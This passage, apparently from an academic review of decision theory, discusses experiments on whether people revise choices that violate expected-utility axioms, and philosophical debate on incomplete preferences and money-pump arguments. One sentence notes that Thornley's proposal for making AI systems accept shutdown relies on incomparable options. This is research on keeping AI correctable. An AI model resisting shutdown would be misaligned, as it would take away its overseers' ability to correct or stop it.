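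A computer program then showed the student each pair of conflicting choices and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. The student could change either choice, change both or leave both alone. When choices formed a cycle, the program asked for a ranking, which the student could decline to give. The program then showed any remaining conflicts again. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students repeated the whole exercise, most with different amounts of money.

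The table gives the inconsistencies of the returning students, as a percentage of the number possible.

| Difference between the two frames | Start of first session | End of second session |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing or not seeing the branches of the tree that did not happen | 12.9 | 3.8 |
| Choosing a later step on reaching it, or in advance | 12.3 | 6.1 |
| Choosing the later steps on their own, or in a full plan that includes the choice between A and B | 13.9 | 14.2 |
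| Building a plan step by step, or comparing whole plans in pairs | 24.1 | 11.0 |
| Seeing plans on the tree, or as two-stage lotteries | 22.1 | 8.1 |
| Seeing two-stage lotteries, or the same lotteries multiplied out | 26.1 | 8.9 |
| All six | 22.4 | 8.4 |

Cycles fell even further, from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent of the number possible. Some of the improvement lasted from one session to the next. Inconsistencies rose from 11.0 per cent at the end of the first session to 15.1 per cent at the start of the second, but remained well below the original 22.4 per cent. Memory is unlikely to explain this, because the improvement also lasted among students who faced new amounts of money.

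Benjamin and colleagues tested whether people change their answers whenever they are asked to reconsider, by including placebo prompts about pairs of choices that already agreed. Students revised 46.0 per cent of the inconsistent pairs and only 1.9 per cent of the placebos, so the prompt alone was not enough to produce revisions. But a student who thought the experimenters wanted consistency would also have left the placebos alone, so the comparison does not rule out a demand effect.

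Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that their wording may have hinted that choices should match. The program told students that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in another. The options also kept the same letters across frames, which may have suggested that students should pick the same letter each time. When asked for their reasons, students gave pleasing the experimenters as the reason for under 1 per cent of revisions, though Benjamin and colleagues put little weight on such reports.

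Violations of one axiom, the irrelevance of counterfactual choices, did not become rarer when students reconsidered. Under this axiom, what a student plans to do at 50 should not depend on whether the plan also includes the choice between A and B. But someone who gave up A, a sure $100,000, may see $72,000 as a loss, while someone who never had that option may not. Benjamin and colleagues' model of this idea implied that people should take more risks when they had given up A. In the reconsidered choices, however, people became more cautious about as often as they became bolder. Some students may have had a good reason to treat the two situations differently, but this model does not explain what it was.

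### Accepting rules in advance

Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people which axioms they wanted to follow before giving them any lotteries. Their 110 subjects, mostly students at Ohio State University, could let a rule make a later choice for them or make it themselves. Under the transitivity rule, for example, if a subject chose black over white and white over grey, the rule would pick black over grey. The colours stood for unknown lotteries with real cash prizes of up to $30.

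People might accept a rule to please the experimenter or to avoid deciding, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that would pick grey over black in the same situation. About 85 per cent of subjects accepted each axiom, and about 10 per cent accepted the opposites.

The subjects then made 33 choices between lotteries. Nielsen and Rehbeck modelled many of these on problems from earlier studies that had found violations, but changed the payments. Accepting a rule did not help people follow it, as those who had accepted a rule violated it 30 per cent of the time and those who had not, 24 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Finally, subjects saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their own choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. Across 468 violations, they corrected their choices in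 47 per cent of cases, dropped the rule in 13 per cent and left the conflict unresolved in 37 per cent.

These averages combine very different results. The table gives percentages of violations, with the number of violations of each opposite rule in brackets.

| Axiom | What it requires | Choices corrected | Rule dropped | Left standing | Corrected to fit the opposite rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
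| Consistency | Picking the same option when the same choice comes up again | 79 | 0 | 13 | 43 (7) |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Picking the same option when an unchosen third option disappears | 78 | 2 | 19 | 14 (42) |
| Transitivity | Picking p over r after picking p over q and q over r | 66 | 5 | 17 | 0 (22) |
| Branch independence | Choosing the same way when a part shared by both lotteries changes | 55 | 0 | 41 | 25 (8) |
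| Independence | Choosing the same way after mixing both lotteries with a third | 34 | 16 | 47 | 24 (29) |
| Stochastic dominance | Picking the lottery with chances at least as good at every level of gain, and better at some | 29 | 21 | 49 | 44 (16) |

The low rate of correction for stochastic dominance is surprising, because these violations are the hardest to defend. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered subjects, for instance, the following two lotteries:

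| Lottery | Prizes |
|---|---|
| A | $9.75 with probability 0.85; $9 with probability 0.05; $1.25 with probability 0.10 |
| B | $9.75 with probability 0.90; $1.50 with probability 0.05; $1.25 with probability 0.05 |

Lottery B is better than lottery A because it raises the prize from $9 to $9.75 at one 5 per cent chance and from $1.25 to $1.50 at another. A looks attractive because it has two large prizes instead of one. Fifty-nine subjects chose A after accepting the dominance rule. When they saw the conflict, 20 corrected the choice, 11 dropped the rule and 27 changed nothing. It is hard to believe that most of the 38 who kept A really wanted the worse lottery, so a choice that people keep after reconsidering it may still be a mistake.

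Some people may have left conflicts unresolved because they were tired. In another version of the experiment, subjects had to pay $1 to make their own choice instead of using a rule. They left 33 per cent of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 65 per cent at their last.

One of the independence problems resembles the Allais problem. Subjects chose between $10 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $13.50, and also between a 25 per cent chance of $10 and a 20 per cent chance of $13.50. Of the 37 who had accepted the independence rule and then violated it here, 11 corrected their choices, 4 dropped the rule and 21 left the conflict unresolved. These results are closer to Slovic and Tversky's than the overall figure of 47 per cent suggests.

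### Which corrections favour the axioms

People might correct their choices to fit any rule they have accepted. To show that the axioms themselves appeal to people, an experiment has to find that people correct violations of an axiom more often than violations of its opposite. Bayle and colleagues reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one axiom at a time, giving each person equal weight however many violations they had made. They found a reliable difference for independence of irrelevant alternatives and for transitivity, but not for the other four axioms.

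The lack of a reliable difference is weak evidence where few people accepted the opposite rule. For consistency, subjects corrected 79 per cent of violations of the axiom and 43 per cent of violations of its opposite, but there were only seven violations of the opposite. The comparison for branch independence has the same problem. Bayle and colleagues recommend a larger study of consistency.

The evidence on independence is much better. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online experiment with 500 people, 75 per cent of whom accepted the independence rule in the abstract and 25 per cent its opposite. People corrected 31 per cent of their violations of each rule, so those who accepted independence were no more willing to change their choices to follow it than those who accepted the opposite rule were to follow theirs.

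Bayle and colleagues then tested independence of irrelevant alternatives in a new online experiment with 451 people. It confirmed the earlier result, although the effect was smaller. On average, people corrected 21 per cent of their violations of the axiom and 7 per cent of their violations of its opposite. However, 78 per cent accepted the axiom and 51 per cent accepted its opposite, so at least 29 per cent accepted both, even though the two rules pick different options in the same situation. This suggests that many online participants did not understand the rules or did not read them carefully, so accepting a rule does not always mean agreeing with it.

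Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations for the results on independence. People may reject the axiom, or they may find it too complicated to see that they have violated it, since it involves mixtures of lotteries. An analyst would keep the choices if people reject the axiom, but might discard them if people are confused.

In the online experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck gave people a test of cognitive reflection, in which the obvious answers are wrong. Among people with below-average scores who had violated independence, 36 per cent corrected their choices and 17 per cent dropped the rule. Among those with above-average scores, 27 per cent corrected their choices and 30 per cent dropped the rule. If confusion were the only reason for keeping a violation, we would expect the higher scorers to side with independence more often. They did not, so some of them may have understood independence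 and disagreed with it.

### Why the experiments disagree

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design favoured the axioms. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, they ran a modified version with 237 people in Bonn and classed most of the clear violations as intentional.

Their lotteries gave people a possible reason to violate each axiom, which was to avoid regret. In this example, a random number determines which column applies:

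| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20 per cent chance of €30, but Lottery 1 gives a 42 per cent chance of €9 and Lottery 2 only a 38 per cent chance. Lottery 1 therefore stochastically dominates Lottery 2. But if the last column comes up, someone who took Lottery 1 gets nothing and knows they would have won €30 with Lottery 2. A person who dreads this may prefer Lottery 2.

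Herweg and colleagues tested stochastic dominance, transitivity, branch independence and a different axiom that they also call consistency. Under their version, if two lotteries offer the same chances of the same prizes, a person should rank both the same way against any third lottery, even if the prizes are in different columns. They left out the opposite rules and called the axioms "choice assistants". At the end, all participants reviewed all their choices, whether or not they had violated an axiom.

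Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up accepting the axiom, and as intentional if the person kept violating the axiom and ended up not accepting it. Four axioms for each of 237 people gave 948 cases. In 59 per cent of them, the person never violated the axiom, and in another 16 per cent the behaviour was hard to classify. Of the remaining quarter, 70 per cent were intentional violations and 30 per cent were mistakes. Herweg and colleagues also report that 52 per cent of the people they could clearly classify violated axioms intentionally, but this is only about 23 per cent of all participants.

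The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. One is that Nielsen and Rehbeck included opposite rules, which may have made the axioms look good by contrast. Herweg and colleagues left these out, and acceptance ranged from 83 per cent for stochastic dominance to 40 per cent for branch independence, compared with 90 and 82 per cent in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. But Herweg and colleagues also changed the descriptions of the axioms, so we cannot tell how much of the fall is due to removing the opposite rules.

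The effect of whom the analyst includes is easier to measure. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people revise their violations of an axiom only if they had accepted it beforehand. Humphrey and Kruse objected that this leaves out the people most likely to reject the axiom. To check this, Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction to their own data. They also showed another 112 people only a plain list of prizes and probabilities, so that possible regrets were not visible. The table gives intentional violations as a percentage of all violations that the researchers could clearly classify.

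| Axiom | Everyone | Only people who first accepted the axiom | Plain list of prizes, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 45.3 | 12.8 | No violations |
| Transitivity | 73.2 | 43.4 | 83.3 |
| Consistency | 75.0 | 45.0 | 71.4 |
| Branch independence | 90.6 | 62.5 | 86.5 |

Leaving out the people who had not accepted an axiom lowered the intentional share by about 30 percentage points in each case. Hiding the possible regrets made little difference except for stochastic dominance, where the plain list made the better lottery easy to spot and nobody chose the worse one. The disagreement therefore seems to depend more on which people are included than on whether they can see what they might regret.

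Someone who turns down a rule has not necessarily rejected the axiom behind it. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that a person who agrees with an axiom and expects to follow it anyway has little reason to let a rule choose for them. Herweg and colleagues' scheme would count such a person as an intentional violator if they violated the axiom by accident and changed nothing at the end. Because the scheme counts a violation as a mistake only if the person corrects it, tiredness and inattention tend to increase the share of violations classed as intentional.

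Herweg and colleagues reply to this problem that people changed their minds about accepting the axiom in 29 per cent of the intentional cases, compared with 3 per cent of the mistakes. Dropping an axiom after seeing one's own violations looks like a considered decision. But in the other 71 per cent of intentional cases, the person had rejected the axiom from the start, and we don't know how many of these rejections were on principle.

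What people are told about an axiom may also affect whether they accept it. Benjamin and colleagues argue that a simple, explicit rule is immediately attractive, while the reasons for breaking it, such as regret, are easy to overlook. Nielsen and Rehbeck also showed people opposite rules, and the results suggest that people do not accept just any rule, but the subjects were not given those reasons. Humphrey and Kruse gave people a reason to break the sure-thing principle, and many then broke it. Nielsen and Rehbeck reply that their own subjects were under less pressure to agree with an expert because they were comparing their choices with a rule they had picked themselves.

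Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman had people make the same 25 risky choices twice and then let them revise some of them, without mentioning any axiom, argument or inconsistency. Benjamin and colleagues report that an index of how well the choices fit expected-utility theory rose from 0.676 to 0.761, about a quarter of the way to a perfect score of 1. Reconsidering choices therefore seems to remove some errors, even without hints about what to change. The index may understate the improvement because people could revise only some of their choices.

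Humphrey and Kruse presented the sure-thing principle as a whole, whereas Benjamin and colleagues broke independence into small steps and found that people mostly came to accept all of them except the irrelevance of counterfactual choices. Someone who rejects only that step can still reject independence, so the two results may be compatible, although neither experiment tested the same people in both ways.

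### Whether revision uncovers a preference or creates one

If a person's choices become more consistent after reconsideration, the person may have had a definite preference all along and made mistakes in expressing it. They may instead have formed a preference while thinking about the question, or they may simply dislike being inconsistent and have changed whichever answer was easier to give up. The analyst has discovered an existing preference only in the first case.

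If revision uncovers an existing preference, people who revise on two separate occasions should end up with similar choices. In Benjamin and colleagues' experiment, people's untutored choices matched across the two sessions 68.1 per cent of the time, and their final choices matched 72.2 per cent of the time. Random choices would have matched 49.2 per cent of the time. Among people who faced the same amounts of money in both sessions, agreement rose from 72.5 per cent for untutored choices to 77.7 per cent for final ones.

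The increase is too large to be due to chance, so people were not just making their answers match at random within each session. But it is small compared with the fall in inconsistencies. Even when the amounts of money were the same, more than a fifth of the final choices differed between sessions. The increase also does not show that the preferences existed beforehand, because people could have formed them in the first session and kept them until the second.

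When the students revised an inconsistency, they said in 46 per cent of cases that they had made a mistake when they first chose, and in 38 per cent that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take the second answer to mean that people had come to understand their preferences better, but taken literally, it describes a new preference. When the students left an inconsistency alone, they said in 57 per cent of cases that the situations were different enough to justify different choices, and in 25 per cent that some of the options were equally good.

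Some students seem to have had no definite preference. In 160 cases, students declined to rank options that formed a cycle. The most common reason, given in 46 per cent of these cases, was that they did not know which option they preferred. In 20 per cent they said that their preferences really were cyclical, and in only 15 per cent that the options were equally good.

Benjamin and colleagues looked for a frame in which people's untutored choices matched their reconsidered ones, but did not find one. We might expect such a match in the clearest frame if confusing frames had been hiding people's preferences. To the researchers' surprise, people did not even tend to revise towards their choices in the simpler frames. Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker and Amos Tversky had a similar difficulty in 1988, when they described a risky choice in terms of lives saved, lives lost, or both. When people saw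 both descriptions, the share who took the risk was between the shares for the separate descriptions. McNeil and colleagues concluded that if a person decides differently under different descriptions, there is not enough evidence to infer what the person really prefers.

Benjamin and colleagues also fitted a model in which each person's caution about risk is fixed within each stage of the experiment, and choices are subject to random error. By the end, the variance of the error fell by about 70 per cent, while average caution did not clearly change. We would expect this if people were removing mistakes. But they assumed that everyone's underlying preferences satisfy expected-utility theory, so the model counts any move towards consistency as a reduction in error, whatever the person's reason for it.

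Some evidence suggests that people value consistency, or at least the chance to restore it. Before seeing any conflicts, 46 per cent of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects said they would rather have a chance to reconsider their choices under at least one axiom than receive an extra $1. In the online experiment, people who corrected their choices to fit independence made their first click after 28 seconds on average, while those who dropped the rule took 41 seconds. The quick corrections may mean that people felt strongly about the axiom, or that they gave in to it without much thought.

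One participant told Nielsen and Rehbeck that the choices that broke the rule were the ones that had "troubled me most to choose", and that they had changed them all to follow the rule. This person apparently used the rule to settle hard decisions, which is sensible, but the changes are weak evidence that they had preferred the new options from the start.

People can usually restore consistency in more than one way, as Savage could have done, so it matters why they change a choice. If they are correcting a mistake, the analyst can discard the original choice as faulty. If they mainly want their answers to match, the choice they change may depend on the order of the questions or on which option is easier to give up.

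Benjamin and colleagues suggest two further tests, neither of which they ran. An experimenter could offer people a chance to return to their untutored choices, and could check whether their later decisions outside the laboratory match their reconsidered ones. A match with real decisions made months later would be hard to explain as a wish to please the experimenter, but it would not show whether the preference existed before the experiment.

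## Whether every pair of options can be compared

Whenever students' choices formed a cycle, Benjamin and colleagues let them decline to rank the options. A student who declined may have had no ranking to report. Benjamin's team instead assumed that preferences are complete, which means that even a student who declined either preferred one option in each pair or was indifferent between the two.

### What completeness requires

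Completeness requires that, for any options X and Y, an agent ranks X at least as high as Y (X ≿ Y) or Y at least as high as X (Y ≿ X). Both hold when the agent is indifferent. If neither holds, the options are incomparable for that agent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose theorem depends on completeness, admitted that it might be more realistic to allow for incomparable options. The economist Robert Aumann later asked whether it is rational "to force decisions in such cases".

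Most experiments make people choose one of two options, and the record looks the same whether they preferred the one they chose, were indifferent or could not compare the two. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) gives an example from interviews about who should receive a kidney. One participant had to choose between a patient who would live 10 more years and had one dependent, and a patient who would live 20 more years and had none. People often hesitate over such questions, contradict themselves or express anguish. An analyst who sees only their final answers will give a conflicted choice the same weight as a decisive one.

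Repeating the question does not solve the problem. If the person picks each patient half the time, an analyst who treats inconsistency as noise will conclude that the two options are about equally good. If the person always picks the first patient out of habit, the analyst will infer a strict preference.

### The small-improvement test

An analyst can distinguish incomparability from indifference by improving one option slightly and asking again. The philosopher Joseph Raz described someone who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Suppose Ana has this choice and prefers neither career to the other. The law firm then raises its offer from $90,000 a year to $91,000. Ana prefers the new law offer to the old one, but she still does not prefer it to the clarinet career.

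So she was not indifferent between L and C. If she had been, then by transitivity she would have preferred to C anything she preferred to L. She preferred L+, which adds $1,000 to L, over L itself, so she would also have preferred L+ to C, but she did not.

The argument is older than Raz's example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Savage hinted at it in 1954, and in 1958 R. Duncan Luce published a version that he credited to Howard Raiffa.

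The test can go wrong if indifference is not transitive. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a coffee drinker who likes sweetness but cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. They can taste the difference between one and three, and prefer three. If one lump is the original option, three lumps the improved one and two lumps the alternative, the test wrongly classifies one lump and two lumps as incomparable, when the coffee drinker is indifferent between them. The improvement therefore has to be large enough for the agent to notice and care about, even when comparing the improved option with the alternative.

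Forced choices can make the result of the test look like an error. Ana might take L over C one day and C over L+ the next, while always taking L+ over L. These choices form a cycle, so an analyst looking for a consistent ranking would have to treat at least one of them as a mistake, even though she never chose an option when she preferred the other.

### What the career example shows

Philosophers disagree about why a small pay rise in one career would leave Ana undecided between the two. Raz thought that neither career was better and that they were not equally good. Ana has good reasons for each, so she is justified in choosing either.

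Chang (2002) argues in *The possibility of parity* that such options can still be comparable. She proposes a fourth relation, being "on a par", alongside better, worse and equally good. Her argument starts with Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, starting with Michelangelo and ending with someone clearly less creative than Mozart, and therefore comparable to him. Chang thinks that one small step in a single respect cannot turn two comparable artists into incomparable ones, so Mozart must be comparable to every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Critics dispute the claim about small steps.

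On a rival view, either one career is better for Ana or the two are exactly equal, but she does not know which. This explains why she would not *say* that L+ is better than C, since $1,000 does little to settle which life would suit her. It explains less convincingly why she would not *prefer* L+. Suppose two closed boxes are equally likely to contain a prize, and someone tapes a dollar to one of them. A person who does not know where the prize is should still take the box with the dollar. Similarly, if Ana thought each career equally likely to be the better one by any given amount, she should prefer L+ because of the extra $1,000.

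Other philosophers, including John Broome, suggest that "better" is vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs does not help. Similarly, it may be indeterminate whether law is better for Ana than music. Chang replies that the hardest comparisons are not borderline cases of a vague word. The small-improvement test alone cannot settle this dispute, because it rules out a definite judgement that the two careers are equal but not an indeterminate ranking.

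### Utility without completeness

Theorists can describe incomplete preferences almost as precisely as complete ones. Aumann showed in 1962 how to drop completeness from expected-utility theory, and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, extended his approach. They represent the agent by a set U of utility functions instead of a single function. For any two lotteries p and q,

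p ≿ q if and only if the expected utility of p is at least that of q for every function u in U.

If two utility functions in U rank a pair of lotteries in opposite orders, the lotteries are incomparable. If U contains only one function, the theory reduces to ordinary expected utility. Dubra and his co-authors proved that, under a technical condition on the set of prizes, an agent who satisfies the standard axioms other than completeness has such a set, and that the set is unique in a well-defined sense.

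Suppose that two functions represent Ana's preferences, one giving more weight to music and the other to money:

| Option | u₁, more weight to music | u₂, more weight to money |
|---|---|---|
| C, clarinettist | 10 | 4 |
| L, lawyer on $90,000 | 6 | 8 |
| L+, lawyer on $91,000 | 6.5 | 8.5 |

Both functions put L+ above L, so Ana prefers L+ to L. One function puts the clarinet career, C, above both law jobs and the other puts it below both, so she cannot rank it against either. The small-improvement test detects this pattern.

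The representation also shows which changes in salary would leave the options incomparable. Suppose that every extra $1,000 adds 0.5 to the value of the law job under both functions. Ana will prefer law if the salary rises by at least $8,000, because u₁ will then rank it no lower than music and u₂ will rank it higher. She will prefer music if the salary falls by at least $8,000. For smaller changes in either direction, she has no ranking of the two options. If she had complete preferences, she would be indifferent at a single salary.

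Ana can rank some lotteries even when she cannot rank their prizes. Let C+ be the clarinet career with an extra $1,000 a year, worth 10.5 under u₁ and 4.5 under u₂. Suppose one lottery gives her L+ if a coin lands heads and C+ if it lands tails, and another gives her C on heads and L on tails. The first has an expected utility of 8.5 under u₁ and 6.5 under u₂, against 8 and 6 for the second, so she prefers the first. Yet she cannot rank L+ against C, or C+ against L, so however the coin lands, she will not prefer her prize to the one the other lottery would have given her. The philosopher Caspar Hare agrees that someone in this position should choose the lottery with the improved prizes.

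Incomparability can also come from beliefs. In a model by Truman Bewley, the agent has one utility function but several probability estimates, and prefers an option only if it has higher expected utility under all of them. Someone may be unable to rank two insurance policies because they don't know how likely they are to fall ill, which Bewley's model covers, or because they are unsure how much risk they are willing to bear, which Aumann's model covers.

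Incomplete preferences also affect how an analyst should interpret choices. Suppose that Ana is willing to take either option from {L, C}, and either L+ or C from {L, L+, C}. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard test of consistency, she should also be willing to take L from the larger menu, because she was willing to take L when C was available and is willing to take C from the larger menu. But she won't take L from that menu, because L+ is better. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) recounts that Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok weakened the axiom in 2006 to allow for incomplete preferences. Ana's choices are consistent under their version.

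### Whether incomplete preferences can be exploited

The main argument that rational preferences must be complete is that incomplete ones can lead a person to give something up for nothing. Suppose that Ana holds a firm offer of L+ and can exchange it:

1. She can swap L+ for C. She does not prefer L+ to C, so the swap seems permissible.
2. She can then swap C for L. She does not prefer C to L, so this swap seems permissible too.
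3. If she makes both swaps, she ends up with L, although she could have kept L+, which she prefers.

Ana doesn't have to make these swaps. She could protect herself by never trading without a strict preference. But if she held L and could swap it for C and then swap C for L+, she would refuse the first swap and miss the pay rise.

Gustafsson accepts that the two swaps would be an unreliable way to exploit Ana, because she may stop after the first. But he argues that making both would be irrational, and that the first must be the mistake, since in the second she exchanges C for something she likes no less. He concludes that she should avoid any course of action that could leave her with a worse version of what she has and cannot lead to anything she prefers to what she has. He then designs a series of up to four offers, starting with Ana holding L, that exploits this caution. She would rather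 not pay the fees, but they are too small to make any law job comparable with any clarinet job.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L, minus $1 | She receives offer 2 |
| 2 | L, minus $2 | She receives offer 3 |
| 3 | C | She receives offer 4 |
| 4 | C, minus $1 | She keeps L |

Ana knows all the offers in advance and reasons backwards from the last one:

- At offer 4, she might choose either option, because she cannot rank them.
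- At offer 3, refusing could leave her with C minus $1, which is worse than C, and could not get her anything she prefers to C. She would therefore accept C.
- At offer 2, she would in effect be choosing between L minus $2 and C, and might take either.
- At offer 1, refusing could leave her with L minus $2, which is worse than L minus $1, and could not get her anything she prefers to L minus $1. So she accepts.

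Ana has paid a dollar for a job she could have kept by refusing every offer. Gustafsson thinks preferences are irrational if they would force an agent to act irrationally in even one possible situation, so it does not matter to him that nobody is likely to make her these offers.

Other philosophers reply that Ana can avoid the loss by remembering what she has turned down. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) argues that no theorem shows that agents who don't maximise expected utility risk choosing a course of action that is worse for them than another available one. An agent with incomplete preferences can follow the rule of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Once Ana has given up L+ for C, she will refuse L. In the longer series, if she has turned down C at offer 3, she will not accept C minus $1 at offer 4. Refusing offer 3 is then no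 longer risky, and she can refuse all four offers and keep L. The rule never requires her to take an option when she prefers another that is still available.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves a more general result. Petersen's agent keeps only the plans that no other plan still open to it beats, and rules out any that are worse than an acceptable plan it could have followed earlier. Such an agent never ends up with a sure loss or misses a sure gain that it could have foreseen, even when chance affects the outcome. Petersen and Thornley wanted to show that an AI system could be competent without complete preferences, because Thornley's proposal for making AI systems accept being shut down depends on some options being incomparable for them.

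### The cost of remembering past options

Thornley's rule can forbid one person a choice that it permits another person with the same preferences and options. Suppose Ana gave up L+ for C, while her friend Ben, with the same preferences, had C from the start. If each can now swap C for L, Ben may do so but Ana must not. Gustafsson objects that L+ is a sunk cost. Ana can no longer have it, so it should not affect her choice between C and L. He thinks she may rationally keep C or swap it for L.

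Broome gives a reason why past choices might matter. When Ana chose music over the better-paid law job, she also decided in favour of music over worse law jobs. She can change her mind only by disowning that decision. This seems right for careers, where people benefit from commitment, but it is less persuasive for someone who swaps an apple for an orange and is then offered a slightly smaller apple.

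The rule also makes incomparability harder to observe. An analyst who sees Ana refuse L may conclude that she prefers C to L, when she is only avoiding a loss. In a discussion of Petersen's paper, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that once such an agent has settled on a plan, it behaves as though its preferences were complete. Petersen replied that an agent that takes C from {L, L+, C} today may take L+ from the same menu tomorrow. If we explained this as indifference between L+ and C, we would predict that the agent always takes C+ over L+, which could be wrong.

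The reply shows that a complete ranking does not fully describe the agent, but an analyst would need to see several fresh choices to notice this. Petersen also concedes that when unforeseen options appear, the rule can require the agent to choose a particular one of two options it cannot rank, but proves that this can never happen for every such pair, however many choices the agent faces.

### Letting people decline to choose

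Some experiments let people say that they cannot rank two options, but one difficulty is how to pay them. If the experimenter tosses a coin to pick an option whenever a person declines to rank them, some people may decline because they like the coin toss. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) used people's answers to estimate their preferences, then paid them according to what the estimates predicted they would choose in a question they never saw. People could skip any comparison they did not want the researchers to use, and could report indifference separately.

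More than 1,300 people compared lotteries online. The payouts depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb on a future date. One lottery paid $2 for a verb and $14 for anything else. In the main sample, 39 per cent of people said at least once that they could not rank two lotteries, but these answers made up only about 3 per cent of all comparisons. People took longest over them, which suggests they were not skipping questions to save effort. When the options were more complex and ambiguous, the share who gave such an answer at least once rose to 76 per cent.

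The same people also made the comparisons without being allowed to skip or report indifference. Their choices then violated transitivity much more often, and incomparability and indifference accounted for about a third of the violations. Nielsen and Rigotti also found that 95 per cent of people, at least once, stated a strict preference in one part of the experiment and the opposite preference in the other. They interpreted these reversals as incompleteness that people had not reported. But a single slip over many questions would be enough to include someone in the 95 per cent, so we can infer little from the figure about how much of any one person's ranking is missing. Reversals were most common on the questions that other people most often skipped. This suggests that some comparisons are harder than others, and we would expect people to make more errors on those too.

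Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, tested for incomparability through people's choices rather than their reports. They designed tasks in which someone with several probability estimates, as in Bewley's model, could choose in ways that models with complete preferences do not allow. About half of their subjects made choices that fitted a version of Bewley's model. Cettolin and Riedl rule out mistakes, distorted probabilities and intransitive indifference, which the coffee drinker illustrates, as explanations for these choices.

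In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), some people had to choose while others could defer. Most of those who deferred departed from utility maximisation mainly by hesitating rather than by choosing inconsistently. A model with transitive but incomplete preferences described most of them better than the standard model of rational choice. However, not everyone with incomplete preferences satisfies the other axioms. *Ever since Ellsberg* reports both incompleteness and intransitivity in the same data, and the multi-utility representation allows only incompleteness.

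Comparisons between whole lives are probably harder than comparisons between small lotteries. In *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, Burone and Decancq (2026) asked 2,050 Dutch adults to compare their own lives with alternatives that differed in income, health and social relations. People could answer "Don't know", and 26 per cent did. These answers usually came early in the series of questions and took longer than others, so boredom is an unlikely explanation. Burone and Decancq leave open whether people found the trade-offs unfamiliar, were still forming their preferences or faced options that really were incomparable.

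### Whether ideal deliberation would fill the gaps

Ideal deliberation should remove any incomparability that comes from missing facts. Nielsen and Rigotti's results suggest that missing facts were not the main reason people declined comparisons in their experiment. Among people who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43 per cent declined at least one comparison, but so did 36 per cent of those who were sure. When the researchers told a separate group the exact probability, the same share declined at least one comparison, although the group declined slightly fewer comparisons overall. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that people were mostly unsure how much risk they wanted to take, which more information about the lotteries would not have resolved.

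Deliberation could still help people who have not yet thought about a comparison. Gustafsson does not count such cases as incomparability, because he defines a preference as a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. A person can have this disposition before making the comparison, just as a calculator can add numbers whose sum it has not stored. On this definition, many people who answer "I don't know" may still have a complete ranking. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, people who had to choose seemed to learn their preferences as they went along, without receiving any new information. But it is hard to tell from such an experiment whether they discovered those preferences or formed them.

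Some comparisons may remain unsettled however long a person deliberates. Derek Parfit thought that the value of very different things can be imprecise, and that we would still find it imprecise if we knew all the facts. A particular person could still have complete preferences. Wlodek Rabinowicz defines two options as on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. If law and music are on a par, Ana and Ben could both deliberate perfectly, yet Ana could prefer law and Ben music. But if it is also rationally permissible for Ana to prefer neither, she does not need to settle the question.

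Even if Gustafsson's argument succeeds, it shows only that Ana should have some complete ranking. She could avoid exploitation by ranking law above music or music above law. Chang suggests that when options are on a par, a person can commit to one, which creates a reason to stick with it. Ana might then have a definite ranking, but her commitment would have produced it, so the analyst could not use it as evidence of what she preferred before. Similarly, SuperReasoner's coin toss would not reveal what Joe wanted for lunch.

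An analyst can leave these gaps in place and make only the judgements on which all of a person's utility functions agree. Ana is better off with L+ than with L, whichever function we use. Many policies, however, require a complete ranking. Burone and Decancq measure a person's well-being by the income that, combined with perfect health and social relations, would be as good for them as their actual life. If the person's preferences are incomplete, this is a range instead of a single figure. Burone and Decancq show that any measure satisfying four axioms must take the form

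(1 − α) × lowest income in the range + α × highest income in the range,

where α is a number from 0 to 1 that the analyst has to choose.

Suppose Eva's range runs from €1,000 to €3,000 a month and Tom's figure is exactly €1,600. Eva counts as worse off than Tom if α is below 0.3 and better off if it is above 0.3. In the Dutch data, only 42 per cent of the people in the bottom tenth at α = 0 were still there at α = 1. Two thirds of the bottom tenth at α = 0 had answered "Don't know". They tended to have higher incomes than the people who replaced them as α rose, and ranked low mainly because their ranges were wide.

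## Whether preferences separate over time

Burone and Decancq asked people to compare whole lives directly. More often, analysts see only choices about a meal, a gamble or a month's spending, and must infer from them how the person ranks longer stretches of life. To simplify this, they usually assume that preferences are separable over time, meaning that how a person ranks what happens in some periods does not depend on what happens in the others.

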